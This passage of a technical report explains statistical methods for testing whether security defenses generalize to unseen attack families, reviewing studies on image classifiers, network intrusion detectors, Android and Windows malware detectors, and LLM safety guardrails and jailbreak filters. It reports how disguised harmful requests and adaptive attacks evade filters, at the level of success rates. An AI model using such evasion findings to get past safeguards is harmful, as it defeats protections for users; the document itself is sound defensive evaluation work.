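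The formula gives too low a bound on the leak rate if the tester counts dependent attacks as independent. Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks on their output filter. If those attacks were independent, the leak rate would be at most about 0.02% per attack. But they weren't independent, because one adaptive attacker produced all the attacks in each run. Counting the six runs instead gives n = 6, and as many as 39% of such runs could end in a leak. All six runs used the same kind of attacker, so neither bound applies to new attack families.

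### Multilevel models and the cluster bootstrap

A multilevel model uses the individual prompts without treating them as independent. In the lower layer, each attack from family f succeeds with a probability that depends on the family and on whether the filter is present. In the upper layer, the filter's effects on the families come from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both estimated from the data. The model moves imprecise estimates for individual families toward the overall mean, and μ is the average effect across the population of families.

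The parameter σ also lets us predict the gain for a single new family. If gains in the invented table followed a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh family would run from about −36 to 89 points. This is too wide to be useful, but it shows that the next family's gain could fall outside the interval for the mean, which runs from 2.5 to 49.9 points. The bell curve is also a poor description here, because three gains lie between 45 and 50 points and the other three between 4 and 8.

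Six families give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 55 points for the table. A Bayesian version of the model combines the data with a prior assumption about likely values. The result may depend heavily on that assumption, so the tester should report results under several assumptions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) still supports the approach. It compared several ways of calculating intervals in simulated small evaluations with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model with a layer for the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

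The cluster bootstrap is easier to run. The tester draws six families from the table at random, allowing repeats, and takes their mean gain. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester uses the middle 95% of the means as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole groups, because resampling individual answers would treat related answers as independent.

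On the invented table, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 12 to 41 points, considerably narrower than the t-interval. It is also less trustworthy, because the bootstrap can only reuse the six families and tends to understate variation when there are few. Cai and colleagues mention 40 groups as a conventional minimum for common methods that adjust for grouping, and *GYROval* cites about 50. According to *GYROval*, tests that should wrongly reject the null 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 groups. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* had only four language models in one analysis, so it reported each model's result separately and gave no interval for models in general. A tester with four attack families could do the same.

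A bootstrap can also resample only within families. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for seven held-out attack families in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, so their error bars reflect the sessions they recorded but not the choice of families. Tehabsim and colleagues state that their intervals cover sampling error within twelve jailbreak families and do not measure how well a detector generalizes to unseen strategies.

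### Random seeds

Training the same defense twice can give different results, because the starting values and the order or choice of examples vary by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detector MTK with 50 random seeds. With the language model Mistral, MTK's detection rate for one suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100%, although average AUC changed little. The seed controlled several things, but changing only the reference prompts produced the same range.

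By average AUC, the seed that MTK's developers chose ranked first of about 50 for three language models and second for the fourth. A seed picked at random would land in the top two about once in 25 tries, so four such results would be very unlikely by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose their seeds, but a result from one seed can be far from typical.

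Five seeds and six families give thirty values of H but only six units. The tester should average over the seeds within each family before running the sign-flip test. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 22 points across families, retraining changes each family's gain with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each side has 200 prompts.

| Families | Seeds per version | Training runs | Standard error of the mean gain |
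|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 10.0 points |
| 6 | 5 | 35 | 9.4 points |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 7.1 points |

Doubling the number of families helps more than running five seeds and takes fewer than half as many training runs. A few seeds are still worthwhile for tests of retention, because S comes from the version trained on every family. If that version happens to be unusually good, S is too low for all six families, so averaging over families doesn't remove the error.

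### Versions that share training data

The t-interval and the sign-flip test both assume that the results for different families are independent. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) lists independence among the sign-flip test's standard assumptions. In a leave-one-family-out test with six families, however, any two retrained versions share four of their five training families. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) points out that such overlap usually makes error estimates dependent, so the standard interval formula does not apply directly.

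We can't fully determine from the data how strongly the family results depend on each other. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) describes a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of cross-validation variance is unbiased for every data distribution. If every pair of family results had a correlation of 0.2, six families would provide as much information about the mean as three independent ones.

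Overlap may matter less than this suggests. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) argues that overlapping training sets do not by themselves increase the main part of the variance, and that there is no general justification for the common belief that leave-one-out tests are especially noisy. This theory may not carry over to attack families, because leaving out one family of six may remove the only examples of some method, whereas leaving out one photograph among thousands hardly changes a classifier. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from dependence, since versions of a defense trained on different mixtures of attacks have different learning problems.

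Related families are a more obvious source of dependence. If A and C are closely related, each is in the training set when the other is held out, so both get high gains for the same reason. The tester can merge them, which leaves one fewer unit to test, or report the result both with them merged and with them separate.

With enough families, the tester can avoid overlapping training sets by training the defense once on half of the families and testing it on the rest. All the results then come from one trained version, so the tester only has to ask whether the test families are independent draws. This also evaluates a defense that someone could deploy, whereas a leave-one-family-out test mostly measures the training recipe's average performance. In one simulation in *Cross-validation* (2021), the cross-validated error had a correlation below 1% with the error of the particular model trained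 on all the data.

### Correcting for several tests

A developer who tries ten versions of a useless filter, each with its own independent test at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false success. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten p-values would have to be 0.005 or lower. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* applies such corrections to all the comparisons the user ran, because correcting only for those the user chose to report would undercount the tests.

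Having few attack families limits how many tests the tester can correct for. With six families, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, which is significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for three tests but not for four. Reaching significance after a correction for ten tests requires at least eight families.

The correction is also necessary when the developer wants to say which families a filter covers. In the invented table, with 200 prompts on each side, the gains for A, C and F are far too large to be due to chance. The p-values for B, D and E are about 0.05, 0.2 and 0.16, and none counts as evidence of a gain after Holm's correction. The developer could claim that the filter reduces attacks from A, C and F and has an average gain across all six families, but not that it helps against every family.

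Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, corrected for multiple testing across five safety filters and two language models that accept images. Their defense restates a disguised request in plain language before the filter checks it. The filter can also check the original text. The only improvements that remained statistically significant after the correction came from this extra check.

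### Preregistration

The tester has to choose the seeds, the statistical test and the corrections, as well as the families, ρ, τ and the false-positive limit, and each choice can affect the result. In preregistration, the tester commits to all of them and to a criterion for success before seeing any results, preferably in a dated document that someone else holds.

Sadhu and colleagues did this for their compliance detector. In each of 20 regulatory domains, they compared it with the best of several simple baselines, such as word count or text length. The detector beat the best baseline in 11 domains, one fewer than their criterion required. A win counted only if its 95% interval excluded zero after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false successes among the results declared significant.

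An earlier calculation, which gave 13, had two errors. First, the code selected baselines by name and silently dropped one, a sentiment measure trained on movie reviews. That measure was the strongest baseline in 14 of the 20 domains. Second, the corrected p-value for one domain was exactly 0.05, but the computer rounded it to just below 0.05 and counted the domain as a success.

The detector's average AUC was still 0.952, against 0.925 for the best baseline in each domain. Sadhu and colleagues reported that the detector had not met its fixed criterion. Without that criterion, they could easily have reported that it beat simple methods on average and in most domains.

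In a held-out family test, it would help to run the analysis code on invented data with known successes and failures before running any real attack. Checking that every listed baseline appears in the output would have caught the missing one here.

### Attackers choose what comes next

All these methods for drawing conclusions about new families assume that the tested families resemble future ones. Abadie and colleagues observe that economists' data rarely come from a random sample of groups, although the usual formulas assume they do. Tested attack families aren't a random sample either, because testers use the attacks they know about, often those with published code, and nobody has a list of future methods to sample from.

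Attackers also look for whatever still works. Even if a defense stops all twenty families tested, 14% of families could still breach it. If that many could, an attacker who tried five new families at random would have about a 53% chance of finding one that works. A skilled attacker would do better than random by studying the defense. A successful defense also changes the population of attacks, because attackers give up the families it stops and put their effort into others.

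The choice of attack matters even among known attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven ways of disguising harmful requests. Against the best single safety filter, a disguise succeeded on average for 17% to 20% of requests. But 66% of requests on one language model and 82% on the other succeeded with at least one of the eleven disguises.

A larger sample of known attacks can't remove this problem, but the tester can make the claim more precise. They can define a finite list, such as every family in a published taxonomy on a given date, and test all of it. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the prompts and the training runs, but the result doesn't extend to families outside the list. The tester can also ask several independent teams to invent families without seeing the defense's training data. These families are closer to what a new attacker might produce, but ideas from the same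 team may be related, in which case the number of teams is a safer sample size than the number of families.

After deployment, the company running the defense can watch for attacks that no longer resemble the tested ones. Qian and colleagues' monitor averages the evidence over the ten most recent attack prompts and raises an alarm if no known attack method fits them for three steps in a row. In their experiments, it detected 46% of unseen attack methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Either version, when added to an existing filter, flagged 7 to 10% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. The monitor needs a run of prompts from the same new method, so it has too few prompts to detect an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt.

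## What held-out tests show for image, malware and intrusion defenses

Researchers have run more held-out tests on classifiers and detectors than on chatbots, partly because scoring is easier. An image has a correct label and a program either is or isn't malware, so the tester doesn't need a judge to score the results.

### Image classifiers and the UAR score

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test for image models trained on ordinary noise, with a limit on either the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (ℓ2). The test uses six other attacks. One limits the sum of all pixel changes (ℓ1), and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimizes each distortion against the model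 under test, so these are adaptive attacks. In the paper's experiments, optimized light snow exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

They measured a model's performance against an attack A with a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(ε₁) + … + Acc(ε₆)] / [ATA(ε₁) + … + ATA(ε₆)]

Here ε₁ to ε₆ are six sizes of the distortion, from barely harmful to severe, and Acc is the model's accuracy under attack at each size. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at that size with models trained on attack A. A UAR of 100 means the model does as well against A as models trained on it.

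Without the division, scores for different attacks would not be comparable. At the largest attack size, models trained on the JPEG attack were right only 1.1% of the time, while models trained on fog were right 64.7% of the time. Averaged over the six sizes, trained models reached about 59% accuracy against JPEG and 75% against fog. A defense with an average accuracy of 30% would get a UAR of about 51 for JPEG and 40 for fog, because 30% is closer to the trained models' average against JPEG. Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, so another tester can calculate a UAR from six attack runs without training any models.

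Testing at six attack sizes also shows whether protection holds as an attack gets stronger. A model trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist slight warping, but its accuracy collapsed under stronger warping. A tester who tried only slight warps would have wrongly concluded that protection carried over.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks, using photographs in 100 classes. The table gives some of their results. The last column averages the UAR over the six test attacks, none of which these models had trained on.

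| Training | Accuracy without attack | UAR, ℓ∞ noise | UAR, ℓ2 noise | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, size 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both, sizes 16 and 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

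Training on mild ℓ∞ noise improved the average score across all attacks. As the training noise grew from size 4 to 16, the score against ℓ∞ noise kept rising while the average against held-out attacks fell, so a developer who tested only on ℓ∞ noise would have picked the model that generalizes worse. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise took twice the computation of training on ℓ2 noise alone and raised the best average by 0.2 points.

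Other distortions gave similarly mixed results. Training on warping raised the UAR for ℓ∞ noise from 7 to 37. Stronger training on warping raised the UAR for warping itself from 68 to 91 but lowered the UAR for ℓ∞ noise to 31. Stronger training on ℓ1 noise, which is more similar to ℓ∞ noise than warping is, raised the score for ℓ∞ noise further, from 50 to 59. When Kang and colleagues trained on warping and ℓ∞ noise together, none of the resulting models scored as high on warping as the best model trained on warping alone.

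### What the image results say about the nulls

UAR resembles retention, but it doesn't subtract the undefended model's score, so a model with no defense scores 14 instead of zero. Subtracting this baseline gives the best ℓ2 model a rough retention of (50.7 − 14.0) / (100 − 14.0), or about 0.43. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the models used to set the score of 100 were each trained on a single attack, while the "seen" version in a leave-one-family-out test has to cover every family. Even so, an estimate of 0.43 is too low to reject the null of insufficient retention at ρ = 0.5.

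The no-gain null is easier to reject. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, a training method that mixes random, ordinary alterations of each image and uses no adversarial examples. Compared with the same network without it, AugMix raised the UAR by 14.2 points for ℓ1 noise, 13.9 for warping, 12.8 for fog, 12.8 for snow and 6.2 for Gabor noise, and left it unchanged for JPEG. In the sign-flip test, only two of the 64 sign combinations give a mean as high as the observed one, so p is about 0.03 and the tester rejects the null. AugMix did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it left the model easy to fool, with a mean UAR of only 23 and an average accuracy of about 1% under the JPEG attack.

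For the ℓ2 model, Kang and colleagues report large improvements against every test attack except fog. If fog had the smallest change of the six, the p-value is again at most 0.03. But an evaluator could reasonably count ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise as one family, because both are small pixel changes. That would leave only five held-out families, and with no improvement against fog, the p-value would rise to about 0.06.

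Kang and colleagues asked developers not to train on the six attacks because the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, is only valid while they stay unseen. But published attacks can't stay unforeseen forever. *Position* (2024) describes a later, larger version with 18 attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues, all outside the usual noise limits, and a score that combines them. It also points out that most research on unforeseen attacks still concerns changes too small to see, although attackers can use visible ones. It adds that one method of improving robustness to unforeseen attacks lowers accuracy on clean images as it is applied more strongly.

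### Average and worst-case protection on images

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 existing defenses on nine types of attack, including noise, warping, color changes and JPEG changes. They ran each attack at 20 strengths, for 2,880 evaluations. For each defense, they recorded the attacks its developer had used, called the learner's knowledge set. A defense has full knowledge if this set matches the test attacks, partial knowledge if it overlaps with them, and no knowledge if the two share no attacks. An ordinary evaluation of adversarial training is a full-knowledge test, while a held-out test uses attacks outside the set.

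Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, is similar to UAR. It divides a defense's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy any model can reach against that attack, which they estimate with adversarial training. But it averages the ratios for each attack, whereas UAR divides the sum of the defense's accuracies by the sum of the best accuracies. Suppose trained models reach 80% against a weak version of an attack and 10% against a strong one, and a defense reaches 72% and 1%. UAR's method gives 73/90, or 81%. Averaging the two ratios, 90% and 10%, gives 50%, because both versions count equally. Retention scores can also be combined in either way.

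Dai and colleagues found that defenses had improved on average, but that all 16 did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. With ten classes, that means the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the worst-case null cannot be rejected for any threshold τ that a user would accept.

However, this result doesn't isolate performance on unseen attacks. Some of the defenses had trained on some of the nine attack types, and the strongest versions of those attacks may defeat even a model trained on them. The worst-case competitiveness ratio accounts for attack strength because it compares a defense with the best available model for each attack and takes the lowest ratio. A tester would need to take that minimum only over attacks outside the knowledge set to exclude those the defense had trained on.

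Dai and colleagues also introduced a stability constant, which measures how fast accuracy changes between a trained attack and a test attack of nearly the same difficulty. For example, a defense trained on noise up to size 0.50 should not suddenly fail at 0.51. The constant tests the second grade of novelty, a known operator at an untrained strength, so a defense can do well on it without covering any new family.

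### An intrusion-detection study with both kinds of test

A network intrusion detector reads summaries of connections, called flows, and flags those that look like attacks. Testers have few examples of new attacks, so some slightly alter the measurements of known attacks and use the results as stand-ins for new ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to use this method and added held-out families only to check that the stand-ins behaved like new attacks. The stand-ins behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the study.

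Zaro started with a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded network traffic, and removed about 385,000 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. Each remaining flow has 82 numerical features, such as duration and packet size. The attacks fall into six families: denial of service (DoS), DoS from many machines at once (DDoS), port scanning, password guessing, botnet traffic and website attacks.

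Two of the four detectors, Random Forest and XGBoost, combine hundreds of decision trees. The other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. Zaro set every threshold to flag 1% of harmless validation flows and ran everything with five random seeds. On new flows from known families, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks.

In the first test, an attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, roughly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. The changes could about double a typical feature's value at most. Zaro ran several increasingly sophisticated attacks, including searches that query the detector for its score, and kept the lowest detection rate across them. The second test left one attack family out of training at a time and reset every threshold after retraining.

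| Detection rate | Random Forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, worst perturbation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| DoS held out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS held out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning held out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing held out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet held out | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
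| Web attacks held out | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of held-out families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Scores in the first row are 24 to 72 percentage points higher than the means in the last row. They also don't reliably predict how the detectors rank on held-out families. XGBoost resists perturbation as well as Random Forest does but catches about half as many attacks from held-out families, and the order of the two neural networks reverses between the tests. The rank correlation across the four detectors was 0.60, with a p-value of 0.21. Treating the 20 combinations of detector and seed as independent would have lowered the p-value to below 0.001, which Zaro says would overstate the evidence.

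All four detectors caught every DDoS flow when DDoS was held out, and Zaro suggests that the DoS flows left in training resemble them. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows after training on DDoS. A tester therefore can't assume that training on either of two related families helps equally in detecting the other.

The smaller training set doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Web attacks made up only 72 of about 40,800 attack flows in training, so removing them barely changed its size. Without them, XGBoost caught 8.7% of web attacks. With them included, it must have caught at least 96% even under perturbation, since its average over the six families was 99.4%. Part of that high score may come from test flows that belong to the same recorded sessions as the training flows.

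### Could weak attacks explain the gap?

For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro could rule out weak attacks as the reason for the high scores under perturbation. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of a finite number of cut-off values, so a solver can check all the possibilities and prove that no permitted change would evade the detector. This is stronger evidence than evaluators usually get. The solver proved this for at least 99.8% of the flows tested with Random Forest and about 100% with XGBoost, using up to 200 flows per family and seed.

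The proof covers only changes within the stated limits. The trees' robustness may also depend on the 40 features the attacker could not change, although Zaro did not test this. The neural networks have no such proof, so their true robustness could be lower than reported. When Zaro allowed much larger changes, the 1D-CNN's detection rate fell to 19%.

The held-out test was static. Zaro used the held-out families' flows as recorded, without disguising them, so an adaptive attacker might get through more often than the table shows.

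### Seeds, ranking scores and other detectors

Some of the averages combine seeds that caught most of the held-out attacks with seeds that caught few or none. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of held-out botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Random Forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The seed determined which flows the detector trained on, so whether a detector catches a new family can depend on which flows happen to be sampled.

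XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on held-out port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% setting. Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic had the same problem. Their average AUCs were 0.88 and 0.90, but they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks. To be caught, a new attack has to look more unusual than nearly all harmless traffic, a good deal of which is itself unusual.

Zaro also tried a simple method for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which trains the detector to classify flows by family and flags any flow that the detector does not confidently classify as harmless. This raised XGBoost's mean detection of held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered Random Forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

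### Which nulls the intrusion data reject

The no-gain null is too easy to reject for a detector because U is 100%. Flagging flows at random would catch 1% of attacks at this setting, so 1% is a better baseline. Random Forest, XGBoost and the FT-Transformer each catch more than 1% of attacks in all six families, so the sign-flip test gives p = 1/64 for each. The 1D-CNN falls below 1% only for password guessing, which gives p = 2/64. The test rejects the null for all four models.

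But the t-interval from the previous section supports the sign-flip result only for Random Forest, whose mean detection of new families would lie between about 51% and 100%. For the FT-Transformer, the interval runs from below zero to 63% because most of the mean comes from DDoS. The sign-flip test still treats the FT-Transformer's results as consistent evidence because all six are gains, although five are tiny and one is huge. A developer could claim that Random Forest helps against new families, but should not make the same claim for a neural network based on its DDoS result.

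Random Forest may pass a modest test of retention. Because it caught nearly every known attack, its retention is close to its held-out detection rate. At ρ = 0.5, five families exceed the requirement and port scanning falls just short, so p = 2/64 and the tester rejects the null of insufficient retention. At ρ = 0.6, p rises to 0.125. The other three detectors have estimated retention below one half. The tester could not reject the worst-case null at τ = 50% for any of the four detectors, because Random Forest misses 52% of port scans and each of the others misses nearly every attack in at least one family.

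These calculations use all six families, two of which are poorly measured. Each seed had only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows for testing, and Zaro draws no conclusions about either family separately. Without them, the four remaining families are too few for the sign-flip test to reject any null at the 5% level. Zaro's own significance tests avoid this problem by making a narrower comparison, between the two kinds of score over the five seeds with the families fixed. All four gaps are significant, which is good evidence that perturbation tests overstate the detection of these six families in this traffic.

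### Further checks and a second dataset

Zaro checked several other explanations for the gap. Weighting the families by their number of flows, which favors DoS and DDoS, reduced it to between 15 and 57 points. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic left a gap of 29 to 62 points for the three detectors tested, although the false-positive rate rose from 1% to about 1.5%. Most of the perturbed flows had inconsistent features. For instance, the stated bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and duration. Making the features consistent hardly changed the results, though real packets might still be unable to produce those features.

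Zaro repeated the main experiment on a second collection of traffic, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds and without the FT-Transformer. Mean detection of held-out families was 83.3% for Random Forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN, leaving gaps of 16.5, 28.1 and 67.9 points. Detection rates for individual families changed more than the means did. XGBoost's detection of held-out password guessing rose from 4% in the first collection to 100% in the second, and its detection of held-out botnet traffic rose from 21% to 99.9%. A family's name is a poor predictor of how hard it will be to detect in another network, which is a reason to repeat a held-out test on more than one dataset.

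Zaro also notes that the detectors were of moderate size, that larger neural networks might behave differently, and that the study tested no defenses, such as adversarial training. The results therefore show that ordinary detectors can be robust to small changes and still miss new families. They don't show whether hardening the detectors would narrow that gap. The next two studies did train detectors on adversarial malware.

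### Restoring an attacker's missing tools

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied Android malware detectors in *REPLICANT*. Their attacker disguises a malicious app by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, without changing what the malware does. Each piece is a "capability", and the attacker has 3,143 of them for the most common way of describing an app to a detector. In this report's terms, each capability is an operator, and all belong to one family.

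REPLICANT learns which pieces to add by trial and error over many malware samples. An older attack, APG, works on one sample at a time and always adds the piece that seems to help most. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven kinds of detector against one of the two attacks, using 15 rounds of attack and retraining, and then tested them against both. The attacker had full access to the detector. The figures are mean attack success rates over the seven detectors.

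| Attack in the test | Detectors hardened on REPLICANT | Detectors hardened on APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| APG | 16.3% | 35.6% |

Hardening on REPLICANT protected the detectors against APG better than hardening on APG itself did. Retention for APG, calculated from this table, would be above one because the version hardened on APG is so weak. Against one type of detector, a support vector machine, APG still succeeded every time after 15 rounds of training on APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT producing many different disguises while it learns, whereas APG keeps reusing a few.

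Both attacks had the same capabilities, so this experiment changes the search procedure but not the operator. One detector type, HCC, was also weaker than the average suggests. APG succeeded against it 51.2% of the time even after hardening on REPLICANT, a rate too high to reject the worst-case null at any τ up to about one half.

In a further experiment, McFadden and colleagues did hold out operators. They hardened the detectors using half of the capabilities. They then tested them against an attacker with that same half, and restored another tenth of the full set at each of five steps. The results below are for attacks by REPLICANT.

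| Capabilities used in hardening | Attacker's capabilities | Hardened on REPLICANT | Hardened on APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| Half | The same half | 8.7% | 49.5% |
| Half | All | 91.3% | 96.1% |

In the first row, the control, an attacker with every capability succeeded only 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened on all of those capabilities. The rise to 91.3% therefore comes from capabilities the detectors had not trained on, not simply from the attacker having more tools.

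Detectors hardened on REPLICANT stayed ahead at every step, but their lead shrank from 40.8 points to 4.9. Against APG, the two kinds of hardening ended up about equally good. The better method looks less impressive when measured by retention than by its lead. In another experiment, REPLICANT succeeded 99.9% of the time against detectors with no hardening, which suggests that U is about 100%. In that case, both methods keep only about a tenth of their protection when the attacker regains the missing half, although the better method had more to begin with.

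These results are far from rejecting the null of insufficient retention at ρ = 0.5, or the worst-case null at any useful τ. Whether they reject the no-gain null depends on the unit of analysis. Over ten seeds and seven detectors, a remaining gain of several points might well be statistically significant, but it would apply only to new operators from one family. The loss of protection is still serious because the attacker needed no new method, only more pieces of ordinary code.

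The attacker in this test keeps its old tools while gaining new ones, which is realistic but mixes seen and unseen operators. To measure H for the new capabilities alone, a tester would also need to run an attacker restricted to the held-out half.

Hardening on REPLICANT lowered the detectors' mean F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. McFadden and colleagues report F1 rather than attack success at a fixed false-positive rate, so a reader can't tell how much of the protection came from flagging more harmless apps.

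McFadden and colleagues also followed the detectors over three years while keeping the attacker's learned strategy fixed. Average attack success against hardened detectors was 0.1%, compared with 9.9% for an attacker who learned a new strategy against them. When the detectors received ordinary monthly updates on new apps, attack success rose to 19.4%. Including newly disguised malware in each update kept attack success at 0.6%. Routine retraining can therefore remove a detector's protection, and a held-out test applies only to the version the tester attacked.

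### Two ways of attacking the same malware detector

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether protection carries over between two attacks that have much less in common. Their Windows malware detector, AdvDA, turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. It is "drift-adaptive" because its developers regularly retrain it on a few recent, labeled programs alongside older ones.

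The first attack was projected gradient descent, which adds slight noise across the whole image and needs full access to the detector. The second, MalGuise, changes the program's structure without breaking it and needs only the detector's score. Li and colleagues trained versions of AdvDA on one attack or the other and tested every version on both, over five monthly updates and at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The table shows four of the nine versions. The noise column uses the larger of two noise limits, and the last column gives the share of unaltered malware that each version caught.

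| Training | Noise attack success | MalGuise attack success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Noise, on old and recent programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, on recent programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, on old and recent programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against noise. U and H are both 100%, so the gain and the retention are both zero.

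The evidence in the other direction is much weaker. MalGuise succeeded against the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, which leaves little room for any defense to show a gain. Li and colleagues trained six versions of the detector on noise, and MalGuise succeeded against them 10.2% to 15.0% of the time, averaging about 13%. The lowest rate is 2.7 points below the undefended detector's, but results varied from month to month by several times that amount, and picking the best of six afterwards favors a lucky result. The data are consistent with no gain, but they couldn't have shown a moderate benefit either. Li and colleagues also ran MalGuise on another detector as a check, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the attack itself can work.

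With two families, a sign-flip test can't produce a p-value below 1/4. The study therefore can't show that protection generally fails to carry over between malware attacks, but it is a counterexample to the claim that protection always carries over.

Some versions failed when only the strength of the attack changed. One version trained at the smaller noise limit missed 3.2% of attacks at that limit and 75.9% at the larger one. Training at the larger limit reduced the miss rate there to 12.1%, but more unaltered malware was missed.

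The method of comparison probably makes all the attack success rates lower than they would be in practice. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues attacked all nine versions with the same malware, using only samples that every version had detected in unaltered form. The weakest version caught only 31% of malware, so this shared set contains mainly the easiest samples to detect. At the strictest false-positive rate, the set had only 54 programs in one month.

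MalGuise produces programs that run, whereas an image of a program with noise added may not correspond to any working program, a problem McFadden and colleagues also raise about attacks on a detector's features. A company might therefore reasonably care more about MalGuise and accept having no protection against noise. Li and colleagues suggest running one detector trained on each attack and raising an alarm if either detector does. This would cover both known attacks, but the combined false-positive rate could be up to twice that of a single detector, and a tester would still need a third kind of attack to find out whether the pair covers anything new.

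## What held-out tests show for language-model defenses

McFadden and colleagues could hold out half of an attacker's tools because they trained the malware detectors themselves. People outside the company that released a chatbot safeguard rarely have the safeguard's full training data, so they usually can't remove an attack family and retrain. They can write new attacks instead, but they have to guess whether the developer trained on anything similar.

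### New prompts for ten released guardrails

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) took this approach with ten guardrails, which are language models that label a request safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers it. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score but classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that generalization, not overall accuracy, should be the main measure of a guardrail.

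However, the two sets contain very different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that allowed every request would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a drop of 32 points, even though it detects nothing on either. The score of a guardrail that blocked everything would rise from 62% to 93%.

Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts across both sets. Together with the accuracy on each set, these figures give a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each guardrail caught. The rates for the new set are ranges because they depend on how many of its ten harmless prompts the guardrail allowed.

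| Guardrail | Reported drop in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | about 50% | 46–53% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | about 59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | about 22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | about 33% | 24–32% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | about 82% | 43–50% | 12% |
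| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | about 48% | 22–30% | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | about 49% | 19–26% | 10% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | about 84% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | about 90% | 29–36% | 9% |

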